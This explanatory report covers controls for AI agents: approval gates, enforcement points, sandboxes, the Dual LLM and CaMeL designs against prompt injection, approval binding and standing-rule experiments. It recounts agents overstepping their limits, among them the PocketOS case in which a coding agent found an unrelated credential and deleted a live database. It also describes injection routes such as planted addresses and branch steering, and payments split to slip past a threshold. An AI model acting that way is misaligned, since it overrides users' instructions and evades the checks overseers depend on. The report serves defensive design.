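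Next, a program outside the model checks the record against a policy. Jing's gate returns allow, ask or deny, and if nobody responds to a question within a set time, it denies the action. Yue's policy might allow the agent to read and label mail, require approval before it moves anything to the trash, and deny permanent deletion. Compaction couldn't remove this policy, because the policy isn't part of the conversation. Under a given policy, the same record always gets the same result, whichever model proposed it. Jing keeps the gate and its policy file where the agent can't write to them.

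Only the executor should hold the mail credential, because the check achieves nothing if the agent can reach the mailbox by another route. In Fatmi's system, the executor also rejects any action that arrives without a signed permit from the gate. Fatmi tried 10,000 calls that went straight to the tool, and none succeeded. However, the developer was testing its own product with tools adapted to require the permit, whereas an ordinary mail server accepts anyone with the password. Fatmi also reports that 0.07% of execution attempts in normal operation lacked a valid permit. Fatmi attributes this to faults the test introduced on purpose, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a claim that nothing can run without a permit.

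Below the executor is a sandbox, which limits the files, disks and networks that running code can reach. It enforces these limits without interpreting the request, so if the gate misclassifies a command, the sandbox can still prevent that command from writing outside its assigned folder. But it can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from one she doesn't inside that folder. A sandbox would have done little for Yue, since her agent was deleting mail from an account she had given it access to.

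Each part should also refuse to act when something breaks. If the policy file is missing or the gate doesn't respond, the executor should do nothing. Fatmi simulated timeouts and emergency stops 200 times, and the system refused or held the action every time. Jing deliberately broke something in 32 cases, such as by corrupting the policy file, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of them.

Refusing by default can hide faults. A programming error in Jing's gate made two kinds of typed request fail every time, and the gate reported each failure as a denial. The overall results made the system look stricter when part of it had stopped working.

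### Decision points and enforcement points

Security engineers pair the enforcement point with a policy decision point, which allows or denies each request. Despite its name, the policy decision point performs authorisation, because the agent has already chosen the action. In the rebuilt inbox agent, the policy program is the policy decision point and the executor is the enforcement point. Separating them lets an organisation maintain one policy for many tools and enforce it at each tool.

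*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale) defines a common format for messages between the enforcement point and the decision point. The enforcement point sends the requester's identity, the action, the target and, optionally, circumstances such as the time. The decision point returns true or false. If it returns false, the enforcement point must not allow the request. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, approved the format in January 2026 (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*).

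The format has no third answer for "ask a person first", so a decision point can return "false" with a note on what would change the answer, such as a stronger form of login. The enforcement point then blocks the action until somebody meets that requirement, as an approval gate should.

*A Decoupled Authorization Model for Agent2Agent* (Chen and Su, 2026) applied the same split to agents that make requests of other agents. An enforcement point in front of the receiving agent intercepts each request, checks the sender's credential and assembles the details for the decision point. It then forwards or rejects the request based on the decision. Chen and Su wanted permissions to fit an agent's immediate purpose, such as finding a flight for under $500, because a standing role usually permits far more than one task needs. Their draft expired in August 2026, and its section on security considerations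 was still unwritten.

A decision can be no more reliable than the details the decision point receives. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorisation systems keep no information between requests and rely on the enforcement point to send everything relevant. If the enforcement point passes on the agent's claim that a mailbox is only a test, or that the user has already agreed, without checking it, the agent is in effect authorising its own request.

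### How much each layer stopped

Jing tested eight versions of the architecture, from no controls to the deployed system, on 313 cases. The cases included 54 harmless tasks and 122 commands that disguised a dangerous action. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the main comparison uses the other 117. Five of the eight versions show the progression most clearly.

| Version | Disguised attacks let through | Harmless tasks denied |
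|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full architecture, no sandbox | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, with a file check before execution | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Deployed system, with sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

The text gate stopped 64 attacks, and the rest of the architecture stopped another 15. The file check made no difference here because it guards against a different attack, in which a file changes after approval. Each of Jing's approvals works only once, for the exact bytes that will run. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36 attacks.

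Jing attributes this last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, to the operating system's sandbox rather than the policy layer. A designer who copied the policy layer without the sandbox should therefore expect a rate closer to 30.8%. The results don't show how well the sandbox would work alone, because Jing added it last, when the gate had already stopped most of the attacks.

The sandbox also caused all six denials of harmless tasks. The gate allowed work in the agent's workspace and in a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder, so some harmless tasks passed the gate and then failed at execution. Making the two boundaries match would probably let some of these tasks succeed without weakening either layer.

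In the previous section's worked example, a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 50. With those values, a gate that let through 7.7% of bad actions and blocked 11.1% of good ones would break even when about 2.4 actions in 100 were bad, compared with almost 4 in 100 for the fallible approver. This comparison ignores the burden of asking, and it assumes that the gate would catch ordinary mistakes as often as it caught Jing's disguised attacks, which is uncertain.

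The 7.7% also comes partly from a prediction. Jing used a model of the sandbox to predict which attacks it would stop, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. The two percentages agree largely by coincidence, because the five attacks predicted to succeed were not the five that did. One successful attack deleted a file outside the workspace, because the real sandbox blocked outside writes on every disk but deletions on only some.

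Jing got better evidence that the sandbox matters from a more direct experiment, which ran the same attacks with it on and off. In 88 usable pairs, turning the sandbox off changed 45 attacks from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

These results call for the same caution as before, because Jing both designed and tested the system, and all the tests ran on a single Windows machine. The deployed system also still scored 23.0% on a separate measure of dangerous operations wrongly allowed, though this again counts a request for approval as permission. Even so, it did far better than an instruction alone. Claude Opus 5, with only the instruction, let through 89.8% of the disguised attacks it faced and failed to carry out 3.3% of the harmless tasks. Jing tested the models on a smaller sample of cases, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference in samples is unlikely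 to explain a gap between 89.8% and 7.7%.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

A gate checks proposals after the agent has made them. A related design is meant to prevent one source of bad proposals, prompt injection, by controlling what the planning model reads. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested using two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

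Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends a request to the controller, which fetches the email and stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. When the privileged model sends a display command, the controller shows the summary to the user. The privileged model has handled only the labels, so it can't act on an instruction hidden in the email.

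*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this as a separation of duty that stops an attacker from controlling which actions the agent takes, though the attacker can still affect the contents of those actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this gap in 2025 and built CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap using their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract it. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model never reads the planted text, but it will then send the requested document to the attacker.

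CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. Because Bob's address came from the notes, the interpreter marks it as untrusted. A policy then determines what the program may do with it. If the address is already on the user's trusted list, the email goes out; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user for approval. This approval gate uses the data's origin to determine when to ask, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment of risk.

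CaMeL's developers don't consider prompt injection solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and too many questions could cause approval fatigue. The split also doesn't protect against a bad plan made from trusted instructions. Yue reported no planted instructions in her inbox, and the AuthorizationBench results suggest that ordinary pressures cause at least as much overreach as injections do. CaMeL could still have helped her, but only if it had a policy on deleting mail.

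The timing of the restriction matters too. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a proof-checking program to establish when a monitor prevents planted text from causing a leak. The proofs compare an agent with an imaginary counterpart that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the counterpart would also leak. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test, because disclosing the calendar is part of its job. It fails if a planted instruction makes it also send a password reset code.

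Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool that planted text could use. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that when the model obeys is fixed in advance. Withdrawing the tools just before the agent reads a secret can be too late, because planted text could already have made the agent send private data left in its memory from an earlier session.

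Under this protection, an agent that has read an email can no longer send anything, so it cannot reply. A monitor that blocked every call would also count as secure, so someone has to check separately that the agent can still do its job. Dongol's proofs cover only leaks, not an injection that makes an agent delete an inbox without revealing anything.

Planning in advance is harder when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote out every branch before it saw anything. A second model then looked at the screen and answered questions that selected a branch, such as whether a cookie notice was visible. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 on the text-based tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. About half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran.

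Foerster and colleagues report that this design kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure is based on five attempts at each task, with the task counted as done if any attempt works. On the first attempt, the system completed 28% of the same tasks. A user who needs the work done correctly the first time would lose much more performance than the 57% figure suggests.

The plan prevented attackers from adding actions, but they could still influence which branch ran. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A misleading web page causes the second model to give a false answer, and the agent follows a legitimate branch to the wrong place, for example by treating an advertisement as a cookie notice. They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and consulting another model, but attacks got past both defences. CaMeL's policies help little here because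 the same click could close a notice or confirm a payment. A plan written in advance does help with approval, because a person can read all of it before anything runs.

Some designers accept weaker guarantees to keep the agent flexible. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends only short hints to a second agent, which acts. In tests, this substantially reduced successful attacks while preserving much of the original agent's usefulness. However, the design offers no formal guarantee, and an attacker may still influence the text of the hints.

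### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in staging, a test copy of the company's system. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion, found one in an unrelated file and sent the request. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

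The agent overeagerly used a credential it happened to find, and it apparently also made an honest mistake about what the volume contained. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Its instructions were never to guess, and never to run destructive version-control commands unless the user asked. The second rule, read literally, didn't cover storage volumes. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, security executive Darren Guccione called the incident an access control failure.

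The credential was a token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it may act for a customer. Crane had created it to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete databases. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and concedes that Railway didn't make the choice of scope obvious when customers created tokens. Abdelwahab also describes tokens limited to one project or environment, which Crane had said didn't exist. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion, but one limited to the live system would have done so only if Railway had also restricted it to managing domains.

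Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately. It was in effect an enforcement point with one rule, that anyone holding a valid token could do whatever the token allowed. It did not check whether anyone at PocketOS wanted this volume deleted. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Deletions through the API bypassed that safeguard, which breaks Anderson's rule that a system must always invoke its monitor.

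The damage looked worse because Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. The most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

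Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disasters. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had spread to the backup records and made the backups appear unavailable. Railway recovered the data, as Crane announced on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Earlier accounts of permanent loss, such as Techzine's, are therefore out of date.

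Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The delay is a form of post-execution review that works only if a person notices the deletion within two days.

Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as it can send the original request, and an agent like Yue's, which has access to its user's inbox, could answer the email. A text message would work as a gate if it went to a phone the agent can't reach.

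Cursor could also have provided an approval gate. Crane quotes documentation in which Cursor promises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. A guardrail that looked for dangerous shell commands might have missed the deletion even if it was active, because the agent sent an ordinary web request.

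Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through it. The service offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that users don't have to keep on disk. The fixed tools limit what an agent can request there, but the PocketOS agent had a shell and a token in a file, so it could have bypassed the safer service just as it bypassed the website.

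## Choosing which actions need approval

Once the agent can't skip the gate, someone has to decide which actions need approval. Requiring it for too many actions makes the user review minor ones, such as calendar entries, and a reviewer can handle only a limited number of requests well. But if too few actions need approval, the agent can carry out a consequential deletion without anyone reviewing it.

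### What to look at

The earlier test of whether a gate is worthwhile requires figures that nobody has for a particular action, but five features of the action help to estimate them.

Whether an action can be undone usually matters most in deciding if it needs approval. If an agent moves a file to the trash by mistake, the user can restore it in a few seconds, but if the agent erases the file, the user may lose a week's work. Deleting the sender's copy of an email doesn't remove the recipient's copy. The designer therefore needs to know who can reverse each action and until when.

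The designer should base the size of the loss on the worst plausible case. Most deletions in a test environment are harmless, and PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion was one of these.

Effects on other people deserve extra weight because a user who can forgive damage to her own files can't consent to harm on a colleague's behalf. Recipients may also act on a mistaken message before she corrects it.

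An agent that has read a bank statement can disclose it later, so reading a file can be risky even though it changes nothing and looks safe by these tests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) therefore gives each tool separate labels for what it does, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anyone else, so that a rule about financial data also covers a tool that only reads bank records. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as sending it, even if nobody submits the form.

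The last feature is how clearly the user asked. "Email Priya the agenda" comes close to authorising the email, while "sort out Thursday's meeting" doesn't. Only the user's own words count, so a request inside a web page or a pasted document gives no permission. Even a clear request may rest on a mistake, for example if the user doesn't know that the folder they want to delete holds the only copy of a contract. Asking before a large, irreversible action gives the user a chance to catch such mistakes as well as confirm what they want.

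### Ten actions of an office agent

Suppose an agent can use an employee's email, calendar, files and payment account. The table shows one reasonable way to sort its actions. "Run and notify" means the agent acts first and the harness then tells the user, who can undo the action.

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search her inbox for a flight confirmation she asked for | Run | It changes nothing, and she named what she wanted |
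| Draft a reply and leave it unsent | Run | Nobody else sees it, and she can discard it |
| Add a confirmed meeting to her calendar | Run and notify | It is easy to remove, but she may rely on a wrong time |
| Move advertising emails to the trash | Run and notify | She can restore them if she looks before the trash empties |
| Rename files in a folder the team shares | Ask | She can restore the names, but colleagues may lose track of their work |
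| Send a quotation to a client | Ask | She can't recall it, and it may commit the company |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | Ask | The money may not come back, and she can check the payee and amount |
| Permanently delete last year's timesheets | Ask | Nobody can restore them, and payroll may still need them |
| Open colleagues' private messages to fill in a detail | Never | The colleagues haven't agreed, and she can't agree for them |
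| Change its own permission rules | Never | It could then permit itself anything else |

Some of these are debatable. For example, renaming could move up to "run and notify" if the shared folder keeps a history of file names. "Never" applies only to the agent, and a person may still do the task by hand. It suits actions that no ordinary request would justify and those where a mistaken approval would be disastrous, because asking the fallible approver from the earlier example would only halve the harm.

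### How deployed systems sort actions

Deployed systems differ in who decides which actions need approval. In ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, the model made many of these decisions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases and emails, and refused some tasks outright, including bank transfers. The card also describes "Watch Mode", which paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email and banking, if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

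In OpenAI's tests, the model asked for approval in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of those involving critical actions such as payments. It refused only 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for a version of its predecessor, Operator. For the most serious actions, the model was therefore less reliable at refusing than at asking. Both behaviours depended on its training, whereas a rule in the harness could block every transfer it recognised.

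OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the effect of a written confirmation policy that the model only reads, in tests with realistic workplace software and deliberately ambiguous instructions. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks barely changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). A written policy is worth having for a model that oversteps often, but both models still produced misaligned outcomes with the policy in place.

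OpenAI now tells developers to enforce confirmations in their own applications, with instructions to the model as a supplement. Its guidance has three levels:

- The user must take over for the final step of a password change and for bypassing a browser's safety warning.
- The application must ask immediately before the agent deletes data, sends a message, completes a payment, installs downloaded software or changes who has access to something.
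- Permission in the user's original request is enough for logging in to a site she named, uploading files, or moving and renaming them.

OpenAI's rule is stricter than the model reviewer in Yan's experiment, which let an agent message the user's roommate without asking because the task called for it. The rule protects against a badly worded message, but it makes the agent ask before sending every email the user has already requested.

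Under the guidance, the agent should also finish the safe work first, then ask for approval just before the risky action, when the details are known. It may ask about several imminent, well-defined actions at once, but not about vague future steps. If the model sends a batch of actions, the application should stop before the first one that needs approval. Scripts are harder to classify because one script can perform many actions. OpenAI's solution is to put the permission checks inside the functions that the script calls. This matters more now that OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate computers through scripts.

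In Amazon Bedrock, the developer marks which functions require user confirmation. When the agent calls one of these functions, it pauses until the user confirms or denies the call. With the other option, return of control, Bedrock passes the function's name and arguments to the developer's application instead of running the function. The application decides what to do and reports the result. The credential can then stay in that application, as the earlier design for an executor requires. But return of control isn't an approval gate by itself, because the application could run every call it receives without checking it.

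Coding agents give users and administrators more say over which actions need approval. Yan notes that Claude Code enforces allow, ask and deny rules for tools, commands, file paths and web domains. Codex combines fixed rules with a sandbox, whose boundary largely determines which actions need review. Actions inside the sandbox can run freely, and OpenAI describes a mode in which a second model reviews requests to act outside it. This saves people from classifying every command, but the boundary separates actions by where they take effect rather than by how much damage they could do.

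Users can also remove these protections with one broad permission. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted user files in "a handful" of cases when it had full access and no sandbox. It mishandled a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's home folder, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. Codex's "Always allow" option for desktop apps is narrower, but it still covers tasks the user hasn't thought of yet. OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises limiting the option to trusted apps and staying present for payments and account changes.

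### When undoing is better than asking

A question delays every action, good or bad. An undo button takes up the user's time only when something has gone wrong. In the earlier example, 90% of actions gain 10, the rest lose 50, and the fallible approver makes each action worth 5.6 before counting the burden of asking. Suppose the agent acts at once, the user notices a share d of the bad actions in time, and reversing one leaves a cost of 2. Each action is then worth

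0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × [(1 − d) × 50 + d × 2] = 4 + 4.8d

If she notices 80% of the bad actions, the value of undoing is 7.84. Undoing is worth more than asking if she notices more than a third of them, even without counting the time she saves by not answering questions. If she never looks, the value is 4, the same as having no gate.

The comparison holds only if the action can actually be reversed. An undo feature can restore a calendar entry, but it can't make a client forget a price they have seen. The agent must also be unable to empty the trash or erase the history. The undo period must last longer than the user is likely to be away, which is also a problem for Railway's 48-hour window. One renamed file is easy to fix, but reversing 5,000 renames takes a saved copy of the old names and a single command to restore them.

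Yan suggests a short countdown before the agent takes a reversible action, to let the user cancel it. Silence counts as consent, so the countdown suits only actions that would be tolerable if nobody were watching.

### An experiment with standing rules

A standing rule is supposed to settle a class of questions in advance. In August 2026 Yan tested how well this works with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They all supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned task required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass.

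The participants used one of three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided only the actions that a model had escalated. Yan fixed the model's decisions beforehand. It allowed 8 actions and escalated 10, including all 7 overreach actions.
- 35 people first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

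| Result | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules led to far fewer questions than approval of every action but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, though this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required work under all three designs. Standing rules took 13 seconds less than approval of every action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, each person spent about 31 seconds setting the rules, which they wouldn't need to do every day.

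People mostly used the rules to postpone the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones. People couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and only 10 of the 35 chose it.

The group faced 245 overreach actions. Their rules blocked 31 and let 15 run automatically. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran had a person's explicit approval. The approval rate was highest under standing rules for each of the seven actions.

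| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
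| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The shortfall came from how participants answered the approval questions, and the rules that selected those questions contributed little to it. If participants had approved the 199 questions at the same 40% rate as people who were asked about every action, this design would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly as much as asking about every action did.

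The questions went only to people who had chosen "ask", who may have been more permissive than those who chose "never". That could explain part of the difference in approval rates, but not the overall gap in blocking, which counts everyone's overreach actions, including those the rules blocked. Participants with standing rules also showed no obvious sign of rushing. They spent about 9 seconds on each question, compared with 8 for those asked to approve every action, although the latter also answered some trivial questions. Perhaps someone who has asked to see every purchase takes a purchase request as a sign that the system is working, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

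It's also debatable whether an approved action is a failure. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a participant who approves travel insurance may want the insurance. Even without the call to the airport, which looks like the clearest case of a welcome extra, approval was 61% under standing rules and 32% under approval of every action. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. When it later asked to take an action they had said it should never take, they approved it 24 times out of 56.

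The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't isolate the effect of letting users write their own rules. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and the average session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how people revise rules over weeks. The four categories were broad, which may have pushed people towards "ask". Yan also recruited 19 of the standing-rules participants after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people who were randomly assigned.

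Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so satisfaction surveys are unlikely to reveal the problem. Yan suggests showing users, before they choose a rule, which actions it would send back to them. After several approvals, the system could also propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new recipients.

Any such rule depends on software that recognises the action. Yan separately built a classifier that assigns tools to categories from their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. The classifier doesn't examine individual calls, so it would give a shell the same labels whether the command lists files or erases them. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough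 to be a security boundary on its own.

### Actions that are harmless only one at a time

Even a perfect classifier can fail if it considers each action separately. Suppose an agent finds two copies of a contract and plans to delete duplicates. Deleting the first is harmless because the second exists, and deleting the second looks harmless if the gate relies on a list made before the first deletion. Together the deletions destroy the contract. Data can leak in a similar way. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a salary file to prepare a budget and to save notes in a project folder. If the notes include salaries and an outside contractor can open the folder, the two permitted steps disclose the salaries.

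The gate should decide which actions need approval based on the state each action would produce. Before each deletion, it should check whether another copy exists. Before each save, it should check who will be able to read the result, which requires a record of where the data came from, like the one CaMeL keeps. The enforcement point has to supply this record with each request.

The nearest measurement comes from OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each test was a chain of related tasks in which the limits of the agent's authority often changed without anyone telling it. The agent exceeded its authority in 8.6% of seven-task chains and 19.7% of twelve-task chains. If every task carried the same independent risk, the twelve-task rate would have been about 14%, so longer chains may make each task somewhat riskier. The violations were moderate, such as carrying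 information between unrelated tasks, and none caused a severe breach. This evidence is indirect because OpenAI tested the agent's judgement, not a gate that sorts its actions.

A threshold creates the opposite problem, in which one large action passes as several small ones. If only payments above $500 need approval, an agent can place a $2,000 order as five payments of $400, none of which needs approval. The agent may not intend to avoid the gate, since it might just be buying parts as it needs them. With a limit of 20 payments a day, it could spend up to $10,000 a day of the user's money without approval.

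The gate should add the proposed payment to those already made and require approval when the total passes the limit. The running total must be stored where the agent can't change it, and all agents that spend from the same account must share it, or two agents could each spend the full allowance. The designer also has to choose which payments to add together. A limit per supplier misses an order spread across several suppliers, and a daily limit misses one spread over a week. A budget for the whole task catches both. The same method can limit how many files an agent deletes or how many people it emails.

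A cumulative limit will sometimes stop a harmless $20 purchase because earlier purchases have used up most of the limit. An approver who sees only the $20 will probably say yes, so the request also has to show the running total.

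## Making the approval match the action that runs

Asking for approval is of little use if the software then does something other than what the approver agreed to. The approver has to see the real action, the approval has to permit only that action, and the permission has to still be valid when the action takes effect. For example, a manager might approve an accurate payment request, and the agent might then submit a larger amount. Or the agent might submit the correct amount, but an hour after she has withdrawn her approval.

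### A supplier payment, step by step

Suppose an office agent wants to pay €1,840 to Norwood Paper for invoice 2093, and the company requires a manager's approval. For *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up). In this example, the gateway would hold the payment credential and run on a separate machine that the agent can't control.

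The agent submits a tool call with the payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, as Fatmi's system does. It rejects a call with an unknown field or more than one amount. It records the requester, the session and an expiry time. The agent can attach an explanation, but the gateway keeps it out of the standard form.

The gateway then computes a digest of the standard form with SHA-256, a public function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing €1,840 to €1,841 produces an entirely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to write two different requests with the same digest, so the digest can stand for the whole request. Without the standard form, reordering the fields would also change the digest.

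Next, the gateway stores the request and uses that stored copy to build the display on the manager's phone, so she reads the payee, account and amount that the gateway will use. The agent's explanation, perhaps "routine paper order", appears only in a closed box marked as untrusted.

If the manager agrees, her phone signs a number that the gateway has computed:

c = H(h, id, n, g)

H is SHA-256 again, h is the digest of the request, id identifies this approval, and n is a random number that the gateway uses only once. The value g records any standing permission she grants at the same time, and is empty here. The phone signs c with a secret key that the agent can't reach, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The request includes the expiry time, so extending it would change h and invalidate the signature.

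When the agent asks for the payment to go ahead, it quotes the approval's identifier. The gateway checks that the approval is valid and unused, marks it as used and makes the payment described in the stored request. It checks and marks the approval in one indivisible operation, so two simultaneous requests can't both use it.

If the agent resends the details with the amount changed to €18,400, the new digest doesn't match the one the manager signed, and the gateway pays nothing. The agent has to make a new request, which shows the manager the new amount. The gateway also refuses a change to €1,480, which she would probably welcome, because comparing digests can't distinguish a good change from a bad one.

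Suppose instead that Norwood corrects its invoice to €1,480 after the manager has approved €1,840. The gateway still pays €1,840, because that is what she signed. Binding ensures that the gateway makes the approved payment, but not that the payment is still correct. To catch the correction, the gateway would have to check the invoice again when it pays.

### The precedent in European payment rules

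European banks follow a rule of this kind, called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires the bank to tell a customer the amount and the payee of an online payment. The code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the displayed information from tampering. Article 4 of the chapter requires the bank to accept each code only once.

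The rules allow codes based on one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods, provided they meet the security requirements (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018). The EU is about to replace the underlying directive, and Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for 14 December 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

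The rule for batch payments doesn't suit agents well. When a customer approves a batch, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. Read literally, this rule doesn't fix how much each payee receives, so an agent paying five suppliers could move money between them without changing the total. A gate for agents should tie the approval to the payee and amount of each payment.

The amount and payee are also not enough for most other actions. An email can do harm through its text, its attachments or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that showed only the payee and amount, even though the gateway bound the approval to every detail. Attacks succeeded against a simulated approver in 20% of cases, compared with 6% when the display showed everything. The researchers assumed the rates at which the approver missed differences, so the comparison is more informative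 than either figure.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues break the requirements down into seven properties. In the supplier payment, they would mean the following:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, answer or reuse the manager's approval, or control what she sees |
| Effect binding | The payment that runs has the digest she signed |
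| Freshness and single use | The approval expires, and it permits at most one payment |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds the display from the request, labels the agent's own text, and never makes two different payments look the same |
| Non-repudiation | An auditor with only her public key can verify that her phone signed this request |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only payments that match every detail she approved, except those she left open within a limit |
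| Flood resistance | The agent can't obtain approval by sending many requests |

Non-repudiation establishes less than the name suggests. The signature proves that the manager's phone approved the request, but not that she read it.

Kodathala and colleagues used a program that analyses security protocols to prove that ASU binds each approval to one action and uses it only once. Their proof that nothing runs without the manager's agreement assumes that she decides from the request and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else can register the first key in her name, and that the approval page shows her the same request that it asks her phone to sign. The third assumption is needed because the phone doesn't display what it is signing. When the researchers dropped any one of the three, the program found a way for an action to run without her agreement.

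In scripted tests, ASU tied each approval to a particular action and blocked every attempt to change the action afterwards or use the approval twice. When approvals weren't tied to an action, all of these attempts succeeded. This result is almost true by definition, but many products still lack this protection. In four of the eight harnesses where Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding, something could change the action after approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's design for action-bound approvals both resisted such changes, so the technical problem seems to be solved already.

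### Approval from the wrong person

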